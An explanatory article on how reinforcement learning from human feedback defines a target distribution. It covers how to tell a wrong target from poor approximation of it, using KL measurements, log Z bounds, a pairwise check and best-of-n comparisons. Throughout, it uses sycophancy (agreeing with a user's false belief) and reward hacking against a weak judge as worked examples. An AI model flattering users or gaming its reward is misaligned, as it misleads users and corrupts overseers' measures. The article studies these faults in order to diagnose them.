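# How to tell whether an AI model misbehaves because its training target was wrong or because training approximated the target badly

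## Two ways a trained model can go wrong

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in stages. A model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. In later stages, people or other AI models judge its responses, and training makes the well-rated ones more likely. Assistants trained this way still misbehave. They may flatter a user who has a fact wrong, or give nearly the same answer each time someone asks for a new idea.

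Feedback training defines a target, which assigns a probability to every possible response, and then adjusts the model to bring it close to that target. If the trained model flatters users, the target itself may favour flattery, or the target may be sound and training may have missed it. These two faults can look identical from outside but need different repairs, so anyone who wants to fix the model has to know which one caused the flattery.

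### From ratings to a training objective

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A sampler picks a token, and the process repeats until the response ends. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a given prompt, a model is therefore a distribution over responses, written π(y) for a response y. Because responses are sampled, the same model can correct a mistaken user today and agree with that user tomorrow, with no change in its parameters.

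The standard way to train on feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model further on examples of good responses. Raters then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score r(y) for a response y. The usual fitting rule assumes that raters prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If the two scores are equal, raters choose each response half the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, they choose A about 88% of the time. Adding ten points to every score would not change the predicted choices, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

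In the last stage, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model at the start of this stage is the base model, π0. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if developers simply maximised the average score, the ideal solution would be a model that gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring response. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, and with an imperfect one, that response may exploit a mistake in the scoring.

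So developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model. They measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)),

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Its value depends on the order of p and q. The training objective becomes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of the model's responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β permits large departures from the base model and so means strong optimisation. Some papers use the letter for the inverse: in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) a larger β weakens the penalty.

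### The target distribution

This objective has exactly one best solution:

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Multiplying the base model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then dividing by Z, the sum of all those products, gives new probabilities that add up to one. Each prompt has its own Z. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as the base model tilted toward high reward. A response with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, and a response with an extremely small probability needs an enormous reward before anyone would see it.

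The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Write out the KL penalty and gather everything under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y))]

= −β·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / (π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) ).

By the definition of the target, π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) equals Z·π*(y). Substitute that, and since the probabilities π(y) add up to one, log Z comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β·[log Z − KL(π‖π*)].

The term log Z does not depend on the model, so the objective increases only when the divergence between model and target decreases. It reaches its maximum, β·log Z, only when the model equals the target. Although training appears to pursue reward, it fits the model to a target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the identity for any reward with an upper limit and any base model that gives every response some probability. The proof also covers models that cannot represent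 the target exactly, as is generally the case for networks of limited size. For such a model, the best distribution is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*) among those it can represent.

The two divergences are easy to confuse. The penalty, KL(π‖π0), measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, while KL(π‖π*) measures how far it still is from the training target. Computing KL(π‖π*) requires Z, a sum over every possible response, which researchers have to estimate in practice.

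### Misspecification and approximation error

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, which updates beliefs on evidence. The base model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the target is the posterior, which is the base model updated to account for the reward. Reinforcement learning is one way to approximate the posterior, by searching for network parameters that come close to it, and sampling is another. A filter that discards unacceptable responses and draws again also approximates a target, without any training.

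Developers can choose the target separately from the method for reaching it. Suppose their only requirement is that an assistant never swears. They can define a target that gives zero probability to every response containing a swear word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. They can then approach that target by training the model or by filtering its responses.

Korbak and colleagues use this independence to distinguish misspecification, where the target does not capture what people wanted, from approximation error, where the target is right but the trained model or the sampler does not come close enough to it. In a later doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) reserves the word "alignment" for specifying an objective that represents the designers' goal, and compares it to what other safety researchers call outer alignment.

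The 2022 paper is a short theoretical argument without experiments, and it leaves some questions open. For example, Korbak and colleagues note that the Bayesian reading does not yet explain why average reward rises during RLHF roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the base model. They also concede that this reading offers little help with practical choices such as the value of β.

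Anyone who trains with this objective is pursuing π*, whether or not they meant to, and can ask both whether π* is any good and whether the model reached it. This holds even if developers ought to aim for something else, which is a more basic objection and seems a fair one. If a reward really captured everything people care about, including variety, the best model would simply maximise it. The KL penalty would then be a practical measure to stop the model from changing faster than the reward model can reliably judge, and π* would be a by-product of that penalty.

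The distinction is harder to draw when training drops the penalty, as Dymetman notes some recent work on reasoning models does. If a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every distribution that produces only correct answers earns the maximum reward, whether it covers thousands of solutions or repeats one. The objective then has no single target, so "distance from the target" is undefined until someone adds another criterion.

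### From intention to output

Several steps separate what developers intend from what a user reads. Raters express judgements; developers fit a reward model to them; the reward model, the base model and β together determine the target; training produces a model; and a sampler draws a response from it. Errors that enter before the target is determined make the target wrong, while later ones are approximation errors.

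The first problem is that human raters often disagree. Korbak and colleagues collected agreement rates from early RLHF projects, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Raters agreed with one another 68% of the time in a summarisation project and 72% in OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They agreed with researchers 77% of the time in the summarisation project and 63% in a project on a helpful and harmless assistant. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in values, and recruiting raters from a few countries determines whose values count. Liu and colleagues consider it an open question whether a reward model fitted to conflicting raters should estimate an average preference, a subgroup's preference, or something else. Replacing the raters with an AI judge makes judgements cheaper but introduces the judge's biases. Automatic checks of mathematics or code remove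 much of the noise, but they cover only what a program can check.

The reward model then has to generalise from a limited set of comparisons to every response the trained model might produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference between the true objective and the score a "proxy gap", and counts a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true ordering of responses. That test is too lenient for the target distribution, because the formula also uses the size of the differences between scores. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but by tiny margins defines a target almost the same as the base model.

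Even with a faultless reward, the target depends on the base model and on β. If the base model has a strong tendency to agree, the target keeps some of that tendency, and keeps more of it when β is large. The code may also depart from the formula. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses implementations that clip the KL penalty, cutting off extreme values of the log ratio between the trained model and the base model. More data does not shrink the resulting error, because clipping changes the objective. Whether this counts as a wrong target or an approximation error depends on whether "target" means the optimum of the written formula or of the code as it runs, and an investigator has to choose one meaning before measuring anything.

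A trained model can fall short of its target in several ways. No one can list every possible response and assign each its ideal probability, so training works from samples. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) divides the shortfall into concentration error, which arises because a finite set of prompts stands in for all prompts; optimisation error, which remains when training stops before the model's parameters have settled; and generalisation error, the difference between performance on the training prompts and on the full range of prompts. Inputs unlike anything in training cause separate problems. Developers may also lower the sampler's temperature setting, which concentrates the output on the most likely tokens, so users see a distribution that matches neither the target nor the trained model.

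In production, training happens in repeated rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies. If they also use the model from one round as the base model for the next, an approximation error from the earlier round becomes part of the later target. The same misbehavior is then caused by bad approximation in the earlier round and by a wrong target in the later one.

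### One distribution, two explanations

For example, suppose β = 1 and a user states a false belief. The model can correct the user, agree, or evade the issue. The sound reward gives two points for correcting and none for agreeing or evading. The flawed reward, which might come from raters who value pleasantness as much as accuracy, gives one point for either correcting or agreeing and none for evading.

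| Response | Base model | Sound reward | Sound target | Flawed reward | Flawed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects | 0.600 | 2 | 0.917 | 1 | 0.640 |
| Agrees | 0.300 | 0 | 0.062 | 1 | 0.320 |
| Evades | 0.100 | 0 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.039 |

For the sound target, multiplying each base probability by its exponentiated reward gives 0.6·e² = 4.433, 0.3 and 0.1. These sum to Z = 4.833, and dividing each by Z gives the probabilities in the table. The flawed reward gives 1.631, 0.815 and 0.1, which sum to Z = 2.546.

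Now suppose an auditor samples a trained model many times and finds that it corrects in 64% of cases, agrees in 32% and evades in 4%. If the developers used the flawed reward, training worked perfectly and the model sits exactly on its target. If they used the sound reward, the same model lies 0.32 nats from its target. (In the opposite order, KL(target‖model), the figure is 0.21.)

The identity gives a measure of how large that miss would be. Under the sound reward, the best attainable objective is log 4.833, or 1.576. The model's average reward is 1.281 and its penalty is 0.026, so its objective is 1.255, which leaves the gap of 0.32. The base model, before any feedback training, would score 1.2 and have a gap of 0.376, so on this account training closed only about a seventh of the gap.

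Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. Liu and colleagues show that one can turn the target formula around to recover a reward from a distribution:

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z.

We can replace π* in the formula with any distribution that gives every response nonzero probability, and the result is a reward for which that distribution is the exact target. Therefore, no pattern of responses can by itself rule out that training succeeded and the target was wrong.

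Access to the base model and the reward, as well as the transcripts, can narrow the options. If a run moved steadily toward the sound target but stopped early, the rate of agreement would fall between the base model's 30% and the target's 6%. A rate of 32% would need some other fault, such as noisy updates or a side effect of training on different prompts. A member of the public who talks to a chatbot can't make this inference, because they have neither the base model nor the reward.

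### Why the cause matters

Suppose the developers with the flawed reward respond to the 32% agreement rate by improving the optimiser. The base model agreed with the false belief 30% of the time, so each step toward matching this target perfectly has made the fault slightly worse. Stronger optimisation does not help either, since with β cut to 0.5 the flawed target agrees 33% of the time. Under the sound reward, the same change would lower agreement to 0.9%.

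*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses economic theory to reach a similar conclusion, that feedback training can amplify the error when the learned reward departs from true quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides experimental support. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, against a judge that scored responses without reasoning first, and had a stronger judge assess the results. Models trained on such judges had learned to get high scores that their responses didn't deserve, a failure known as reward hacking. The researchers then tried training with no KL penalty and with four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, and the stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every setting. Changing the penalty's strength changes the target, but all of these targets relied on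 the same faulty scores. The test covered only one judge and one base model, and a much heavier penalty might still have helped, if only by keeping the model from learning much at all.

How often stronger optimisation does harm is an empirical question. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that when the score a model trains on improves, the behaviour developers want may improve, stay the same or get worse, depending on the data, the objective and the test. A flawed reward can still be good enough for the amount of optimisation developers apply.

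The opposite mistake is to collect better ratings when the optimiser is at fault. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward models that rank responses correctly but give nearly equal scores to the ones the model being trained is likely to produce, which leaves training with almost no gradient to follow. They proved that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. They also showed, in a simplified setting with a separate parameter for every response, that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slower than a far less accurate one does. Their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this, and in some cases training on an imperfect reward model gave better results than training on the true reward.

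That last result shows that the choice of reward also affects how easily an algorithm can reach the target, so target and approximation are distinct concepts but not fully independent in practice. Even so, more careful raters would help a team in this position little, because they would only confirm a ranking that the reward model already has right. The team needs larger differences between the scores of likely responses, or an algorithm that can learn from small differences.

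## Measuring how far a model's output falls from its target

Before a team repairs anything, it needs to know how far its trained model is from the target. Machine translation researchers faced a version of this problem before chatbots became common, and they could solve it exactly for some systems.

### Search error and model error in translation

A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, one token at a time, and searches for the most probable translation. Researchers call it a search error if the search misses that translation, and a model error if that translation is itself bad. The search targets the most probable translation, so a search error is a kind of approximation error, and a model error corresponds to a wrong target.

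Nobody can check every possible translation of a sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, note that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe. The usual shortcut is beam search, which takes a fixed number of partial translations, say ten, extends each by every possible next token, keeps the ten most probable results, and repeats until the leading translation is complete. Beam search discards the best translation if its opening words look too improbable at first.

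Stahlberg and Byrne found a search method that is guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. Each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Suppose beam search has already found a complete translation with probability 0.001. A partial translation whose probability has fallen below 0.001 cannot lead to a more probable one, so the algorithm can discard it and all its continuations. The algorithm follows one branch to its end before it tries the next, and it raises the threshold whenever it finds a more probable complete translation. Once it has followed or discarded every branch, no translation can be more probable than the best one it has found.

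They ran this on 2,169 English sentences from a standard German translation test, using a Transformer (the type of network also used in chatbots). Beam search with ten partial translations missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Using a hundred took ten times as long and still missed it for 53.62%. For 51.8% of the sentences, the system gave an empty translation a higher probability than it gave any German sentence.

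Exact search therefore produced much worse translations than beam search. It scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, while beam search scored 30.3. Beam search had never returned an empty translation, so its search errors hid the model's flaw. A researcher who looked only at beam search's translations would have thought the model was sound, and one who looked only at the rate of search errors would have tried to improve the search, which would have made the translations worse.

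A larger, highly tuned Transformer also gave its top score to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences, and the standard model did so for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Even when Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, many of the top translations were less than half as long as the source. When they fixed each translation's length to that of beam search's output, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 on the sentences tested. At a given length, then, the search errors did no measurable harm, and the damage came from the model's bias toward short output.

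### Letting one system rank another's candidates

Two years earlier, Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, had tried to separate search errors from model errors without exact search. Suppose system A translates better than system B. A lists its 50 best candidates for a sentence, and B picks the one it gives the highest probability. If B's picks are better than its own output, B's model can pick out good translations that its search failed to find. If they are no better, the problem is in B's model.

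On German TED talks, the weaker system scored 31.96 BLEU with its own candidates and 32.09 with the stronger system's, which suggested that the problem was in the model. On telephone conversations, the score rose more, from 34.63 to 35.94, which suggested a search problem. Niehues and colleagues then compared the probabilities. The weaker system gave its pick from the stronger system's list a higher probability than its pick from its own list in only 2.5% of cases, and a lower one in 90.7%. So the search was working, and the score rose because the stronger system's list left out poor translations that the weaker system rated highly. The researchers concluded that existing search algorithms were good enough and that the models needed improvement.

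Search-error rates of 2.5% and 57.7% are hard to reconcile. The two teams studied different systems, but the method probably explains much of the difference. Both lists of candidates came from beam search, which tends to miss the same kinds of translation whichever system uses it. If neither list contains the empty translation, comparing them cannot reveal that the model rates it highest. Cross-ranking can therefore expose only search errors that the other system avoids. The advice to work on the models was still sound.

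Later work showed that checking for empty translations was a limited test. Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, extended exact search to find the ten most probable translations and graded them with an automatic measure of quality. Their standard English–German model ranked the empty translation first for 64.70% of sentences. Without label smoothing, a training technique that reserves some probability for tokens other than the correct one, the figure fell to 34.85%. Adding machine translations of the training sentences to the training data lowered it to 0.93%. This last model almost passed the earlier test, but the quality scores for its ten most probable translations showed that it still had much to improve.

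Yan and colleagues also found that when a standard model's top few translations were ranked by probability, the ranking matched their quality about as well as a random order would. But among 200 translations sampled from the same model, the better ones tended to have higher probabilities.

Given these results, a model's most probable output is a poor guide to its distribution. A model could give 1% probability to the empty translation and divide the other 99% among thousands of good translations, none of which reaches 1%. Exact search would return the empty translation, even though about 99% of samples would be good.

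### Why the distance depends on log Z

Assistants usually sample their responses, so a test of whether training reached its target has to compare whole distributions. The trick behind exact search also stops working, because it relies on a score that can only fall as the text grows. Stahlberg and Byrne note that even a small bonus for each word breaks this rule. A reward model that scores the finished response breaks it too, because an improbable opening may lead to a reward high enough to outweigh it.

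The natural measure of distance is KL(π‖π*). The earlier identity for the training objective, which *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also derives, rearranges to

KL(π‖π*) = E[log(π(y)/π0(y)) − r(y)/β] + log Z,

where the average runs over responses from the trained model. The part in brackets is straightforward: sample responses, compute each one's probability under the two models, score it, and average. With few samples this average is noisy, and the estimated divergence can even come out negative, which no true divergence can be. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives a steadier estimator, which at each step averages over all possible next tokens instead of relying on the one that was sampled. This helps with the log ratio but leaves the noise in the reward.

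Log Z is harder to estimate, but some comparisons don't need it. Two models trained toward the same target share the same Z, so it cancels when developers subtract one distance from the other. If a second model achieves a higher value of the training objective J, the first must be at least (J₂ − J₁)/β nats from the target. With β = 0.1, an improvement of 0.5 in J proves that the first model was at least 5 nats away. If nobody finds a better model, developers still need log Z to show that the first has reached the target, because every model tried so far may be far from it.

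Researchers can in principle estimate Z from the base model alone, because Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's responses. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this for mathematics problems, where a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The method works well when the base model produces high-reward responses fairly often.

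The estimate of log Z fails when high-reward responses are rare. Suppose β = 0.1, and one response in 100,000 from the base model earns a reward of 2 while the rest earn nothing. Each rare response has a weight of e²⁰, about 485 million, so the rare responses make up 99.98% of the target, and log Z is 8.49. An investigator who samples 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of seeing none of the rare ones. The estimate of log Z is then 0, and the untrained base model appears to match its target exactly when it is 8.49 nats away. If the sample includes one rare response, the estimate jumps to 13.09.

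Taking the logarithm also biases the estimate downward, even though the average of the exponentials is itself unbiased. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) notes this bias, which disappears only as the number of samples grows. An investigator cannot tell from a single estimate whether the sample was large enough.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, deal with this by trapping log Z between a lower and an upper estimate. Sequential Monte Carlo is a family of statistical methods that build many samples in parallel and keep moving effort toward the promising ones. To know which half-written responses are promising, Zhao and colleagues train a "twist function", ψ. It forecasts, from the text so far, how large exp(r(y)/β) will be on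 average if the base model writes the rest. The lower estimate then takes five steps:

1. Start K copies of the prompt and extend each by one token. The token can come from the base model or from a proposal distribution q, such as the base model with its token probabilities adjusted by the twist function.
2. Give each partial response a weight, (π0(token)/q(token)) × (new forecast/old forecast). The first factor corrects for sampling from q instead of the base model, and the second rises if the new token has improved the prospects.
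3. Draw K partial responses from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Promising openings get copied and poor ones drop out.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete. At the last token, use the actual value of exp(r(y)/β) in place of the forecast.
5. Average the K weights at each token position and multiply these averages together. The product is the estimate of Z.

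Each step divides by the forecast that the previous step multiplied by, so the forecasts cancel and only the true reward remains. A poor twist function makes the estimate noisier but leaves its average at exactly Z. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(estimate) is at most log Z, which gives the lower bound.

The upper bound requires one exact sample from the target. The algorithm runs as before, except that at every step one of the K places is reserved for the opening of this sample, so it can't drop out. Including the sample gives high-value responses more than their usual share, and the average of log(estimate) is now at or above log Z. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error of each bound is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Both errors shrink toward zero as K grows.

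In the example with the rare responses, using 1,000 responses from the base model and no resampling, the lower bound averages about 0.13 and the upper bound about 13.1. The true value, 8.49, lies between them. With the second bound, the investigator can see from the width of the interval that 1,000 responses are far too few. With a million responses, the bounds narrow to about 8.43 and 8.54.

In some settings, researchers can sample from the target exactly. If the weight exp(r(y)/β) is a probability, such as a classifier's probability that a story is toxic, they can draw a story from the base model, keep it with that probability, and otherwise draw again. The kept stories follow the target distribution exactly. Another method takes less compute but applies to infilling, where the model has to write the missing text before a given ending. The base model writes 25 tokens, and the researchers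 treat the last ten as the given ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the target for that ending.

Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Their target contained only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the base-model responses used for the plain estimate generally included no such story. Resampling with the learned twists produced tight bounds once K was large enough, and adding the adjusted proposal made the bounds tight at a K orders of magnitude smaller.

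### Measured distances for six methods

Using log Z, Zhao and colleagues compared six ways of approximating a target. Two of them train a model directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, reduces KL(model‖target). Distributional policy gradient (DPG) reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(target‖model). The other four learn a twist function in different ways and use it to adjust the base model's token probabilities. One of these four, contrastive learning, is the researchers' own method.

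The three tasks were generating toxic stories of 20 tokens with TinyStories, generating the first ten tokens of one-star product reviews with GPT-2 Medium, and infilling with TinyStories. Each cell below lists KL(model‖target) and then KL(target‖model), in nats.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
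| Twists, contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Twists, soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| Twists, SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| Twists, FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |

Within each task, every method has the same target, so differences in KL(model‖target) between methods come only from approximation error. On infilling, the KL ranges from 13 to 61 nats. A KL of 0.98 nats means that a typical response from the model is about e^0.98, or 2.7, times as probable under the model as under the target. At 19 nats, the factor is about 180 million.

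The two orders of KL divergence also reveal different faults. For toxic stories, PPO comes closest on KL(model‖target), which it was trained to reduce, but contrastive learning and DPG both beat it on KL(target‖model). PPO's stories mostly fit the target distribution but cover less of it than theirs do. On infilling, PPO is slightly closer than SIXO on KL(model‖target) but almost twice as far on KL(target‖model), so an investigator who computed only the first would miss the second difference.

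These figures don't show which algorithm is best. In the infilling task, DPG learned from exact target samples, while PPO learned only from its own output. PPO's results on the reviews also varied considerably between runs, with a margin of 0.31 around 1.04. The ranking within a task is more reliable than the absolute figures, because Zhao and colleagues used one value of log Z for all methods, and an error in it would shift all the figures equally.

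Since then, researchers have mostly used these tools to train models. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* estimates β·log Z before training begins, as part of its algorithm. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* describes methods that push the trained model's log ratios toward the values the target requires, with the model that generated the training data in place of the base model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the 2024 work, keeps the sampling half of the method but does not estimate log Z. Published measurements of the distance to the target for a full-size assistant are hard to find.

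### A check that needs no Z

There is a much cheaper test. In logarithms, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) writes it, the target formula contains Z only as an added constant, which cancels when we subtract one response from another. At the target, any two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt therefore satisfy

β·[log(π(y₁)/π0(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π0(y₂))] = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

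The left side measures how much more training has raised the probability of one response than the other, and the right side is how much more it should have. In the earlier example of the assistant that corrects, agrees or evades, the sound reward requires a difference of 2 between correcting and agreeing. The trained model's difference is 0, because training raised both probabilities by the same factor. The flawed reward requires a difference of 0, so the model fits it perfectly on this pair.

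The calculation for a single pair has no sampling error and requires only each response's reward and its probability under the two models. A developer can repeat it on thousands of pairs, or plot β·log(π(y)/π0(y)) against r(y) for many responses to the same prompt. At the target, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1. If they lie on a line with slope 0.5, the model is the exact target for a β twice as large, so training changed the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough. If the points scatter widely around the line, training changed some probabilities for reasons unrelated to the reward, and more of the same training may not fix that.

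A single violation proves that the model differs from its target, but doesn't show by how many nats. Passing the test proves less, because the test covers only the responses that someone thought to include. Suppose a model never produces certain responses that together carry half of the target's probability, and gives every other response twice its target probability. Every pair of responses sampled from this model passes, yet KL(model‖target) is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and KL(target‖model) is infinite. Responses from the base model, other trained models or people would expose the missing half, so the developer should include some.

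### Where the measurements stop

The full method takes a lot of compute even at a small scale. Zhao and colleagues measured responses of 10 to 20 tokens from models that were tiny by current standards, and collecting 2,000 exact samples of toxic stories took them several hours. An assistant's reply can run to thousands of tokens, and at each token the algorithm may discard a partial response that would have led to a high reward.

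Getting exact samples from the target is a greater obstacle. Drawing samples and discarding some of them works for an ordinary reward model only if someone knows the highest reward it can give to any response, and usually nobody does. Stronger optimisation makes exact sampling harder. When Zhao and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0.1, they no longer had exact samples and lost the upper bound on log Z. The lower bound still gives a lower bound on KL(model‖target), so it can show that a model has missed its target but not that it has reached it.

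All of these methods, including the pairwise check, require the reward and the probabilities of whole responses under both the trained model and the base model. An outside researcher who receives only text from a commercial chatbot therefore can't use them.

Rare faults also barely affect the total. If the target gives a dangerous response a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in a thousand, the difference adds about 0.006 nats to KL(model‖target), far less than the margins of error of 0.05 to 0.10 on the averages behind the toxic-story figures. A 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues observed such a fault directly in DistilGPT2, a very small model, which they trained to continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The continuations were short enough to compute the total probability of offensive ones exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced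 that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because offensive continuations had become too rare to appear in the training samples. A method designed to find them reduced the probability much further. The average reward was nearly identical for all methods, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the difference.

Even a perfect measurement of a model's distance from its target doesn't show whether the target is right. In the toxic-story task, the model with the smallest divergence best reproduced a distribution of toxic stories. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search had no approximation error, yet it returned an empty translation for half of the sentences.

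## Comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning

Developers can often find out whether the target is at fault by comparing the trained model with best-of-n sampling, in which they draw n responses to a prompt from the base model, score each one with the reward model, and keep the highest-scoring response. Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model as reinforcement learning but doesn't change the base model's parameters, so a faulty learning algorithm can't affect the result. Suppose the trained model flatters users. If best-of-n responses flatter them as much, the cause is probably the reward model or the base model, which both methods share. If only the trained model flatters them, training is the more likely cause.

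The test needs only samples and scores, not log Z or the probability of any response, so it works on replies of ordinary length. Researchers have already used it to study sycophancy. Teams that train directly on comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation, have no separate reward model and would have to fit one before using the test.

### Best-of-4 in the three-response example

In the earlier example, a trained model agreed with a user's false belief in 32% of cases, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the reward or the training caused this. Suppose the auditor now has the base model and the reward, and runs best-of-4 sampling, breaking ties at random.

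Under the sound reward, a correction scores highest. The base model corrects 60% of the time, so the chance that none of the four draws is a correction is 0.4⁴, or 0.0256. In those cases agreement and evasion tie, and since the base model agrees three times as often as it evades, three quarters of them end in agreement, or 1.9% of all cases. Under the flawed reward, correction and agreement tie for the top score, so one of them is selected unless all four draws are evasions. Since the base model corrects twice as often as it agrees, the selected answer agrees 33% of the time.

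| Response | Base model | Best-of-4, sound reward | Best-of-4, flawed reward | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects | 0.600 | 0.974 | 0.667 | 0.640 |
| Agrees | 0.300 | 0.019 | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Evades | 0.100 | 0.006 | under 0.001 | 0.040 |

If the developers used the sound reward, sampling four responses and keeping the one with the highest reward would have almost eliminated agreement without any training, so something went wrong in training. If they used the flawed reward, this best-of-4 sampling does no better than the trained model, so the problem is the reward.

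The comparison should also include the base model's rate of agreement. With the flawed reward, agreement rises from the base model's 30% to 33% and stays there however large n becomes, because the reward doesn't distinguish agreeing from correcting. If the reward scored agreement above correction, best-of-4 would agree 76% of the time, and more draws would raise that rate further. An auditor can therefore plot the rate of agreement against n to tell whether a reward encourages the fault or merely fails to discourage it.

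### The distribution that best-of-n produces

Let F(y) be the probability that a response from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. When no two responses have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Best-of-n returns y only if no draw scores higher than y and at least one draw is y. When several responses tie, the same expression gives the probability of returning any one of the tied responses, and random tie-breaking splits that probability among them in proportion to their probabilities under the base model.

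The distance from the base model follows from this. Replace each response's score with its rank u, the share of the base model's responses that score no higher. If scores vary continuously, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model, and has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ under best-of-n. The KL divergence is then the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n responses. Since the average of log u is −1/n,

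KL(best-of-n‖base model) = log n − (n−1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

Many papers used the formula as though it were exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible responses is finite. In their simplest counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The divergence from the base model can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the value for always returning the better output, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-response example, the true divergence of best-of-4 is 0.40 nats with the sound reward and 0.10 with the flawed one, while the formula gives 0.64.

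The formula is usually accurate for longer responses. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely response. If δ is one in a billion and n is 1,000, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Yes-or-no prompts need an exact calculation.

### Matching the amount of optimisation

Comparing best-of-4 with a heavily trained model would be unfair, because many faults appear only under strong optimisation. The trained model might flatter more because its developers optimised harder for the same reward. The auditor has to compare the two methods at equal optimisation strength, measured by either KL divergence from the base model or average score from the reward model.

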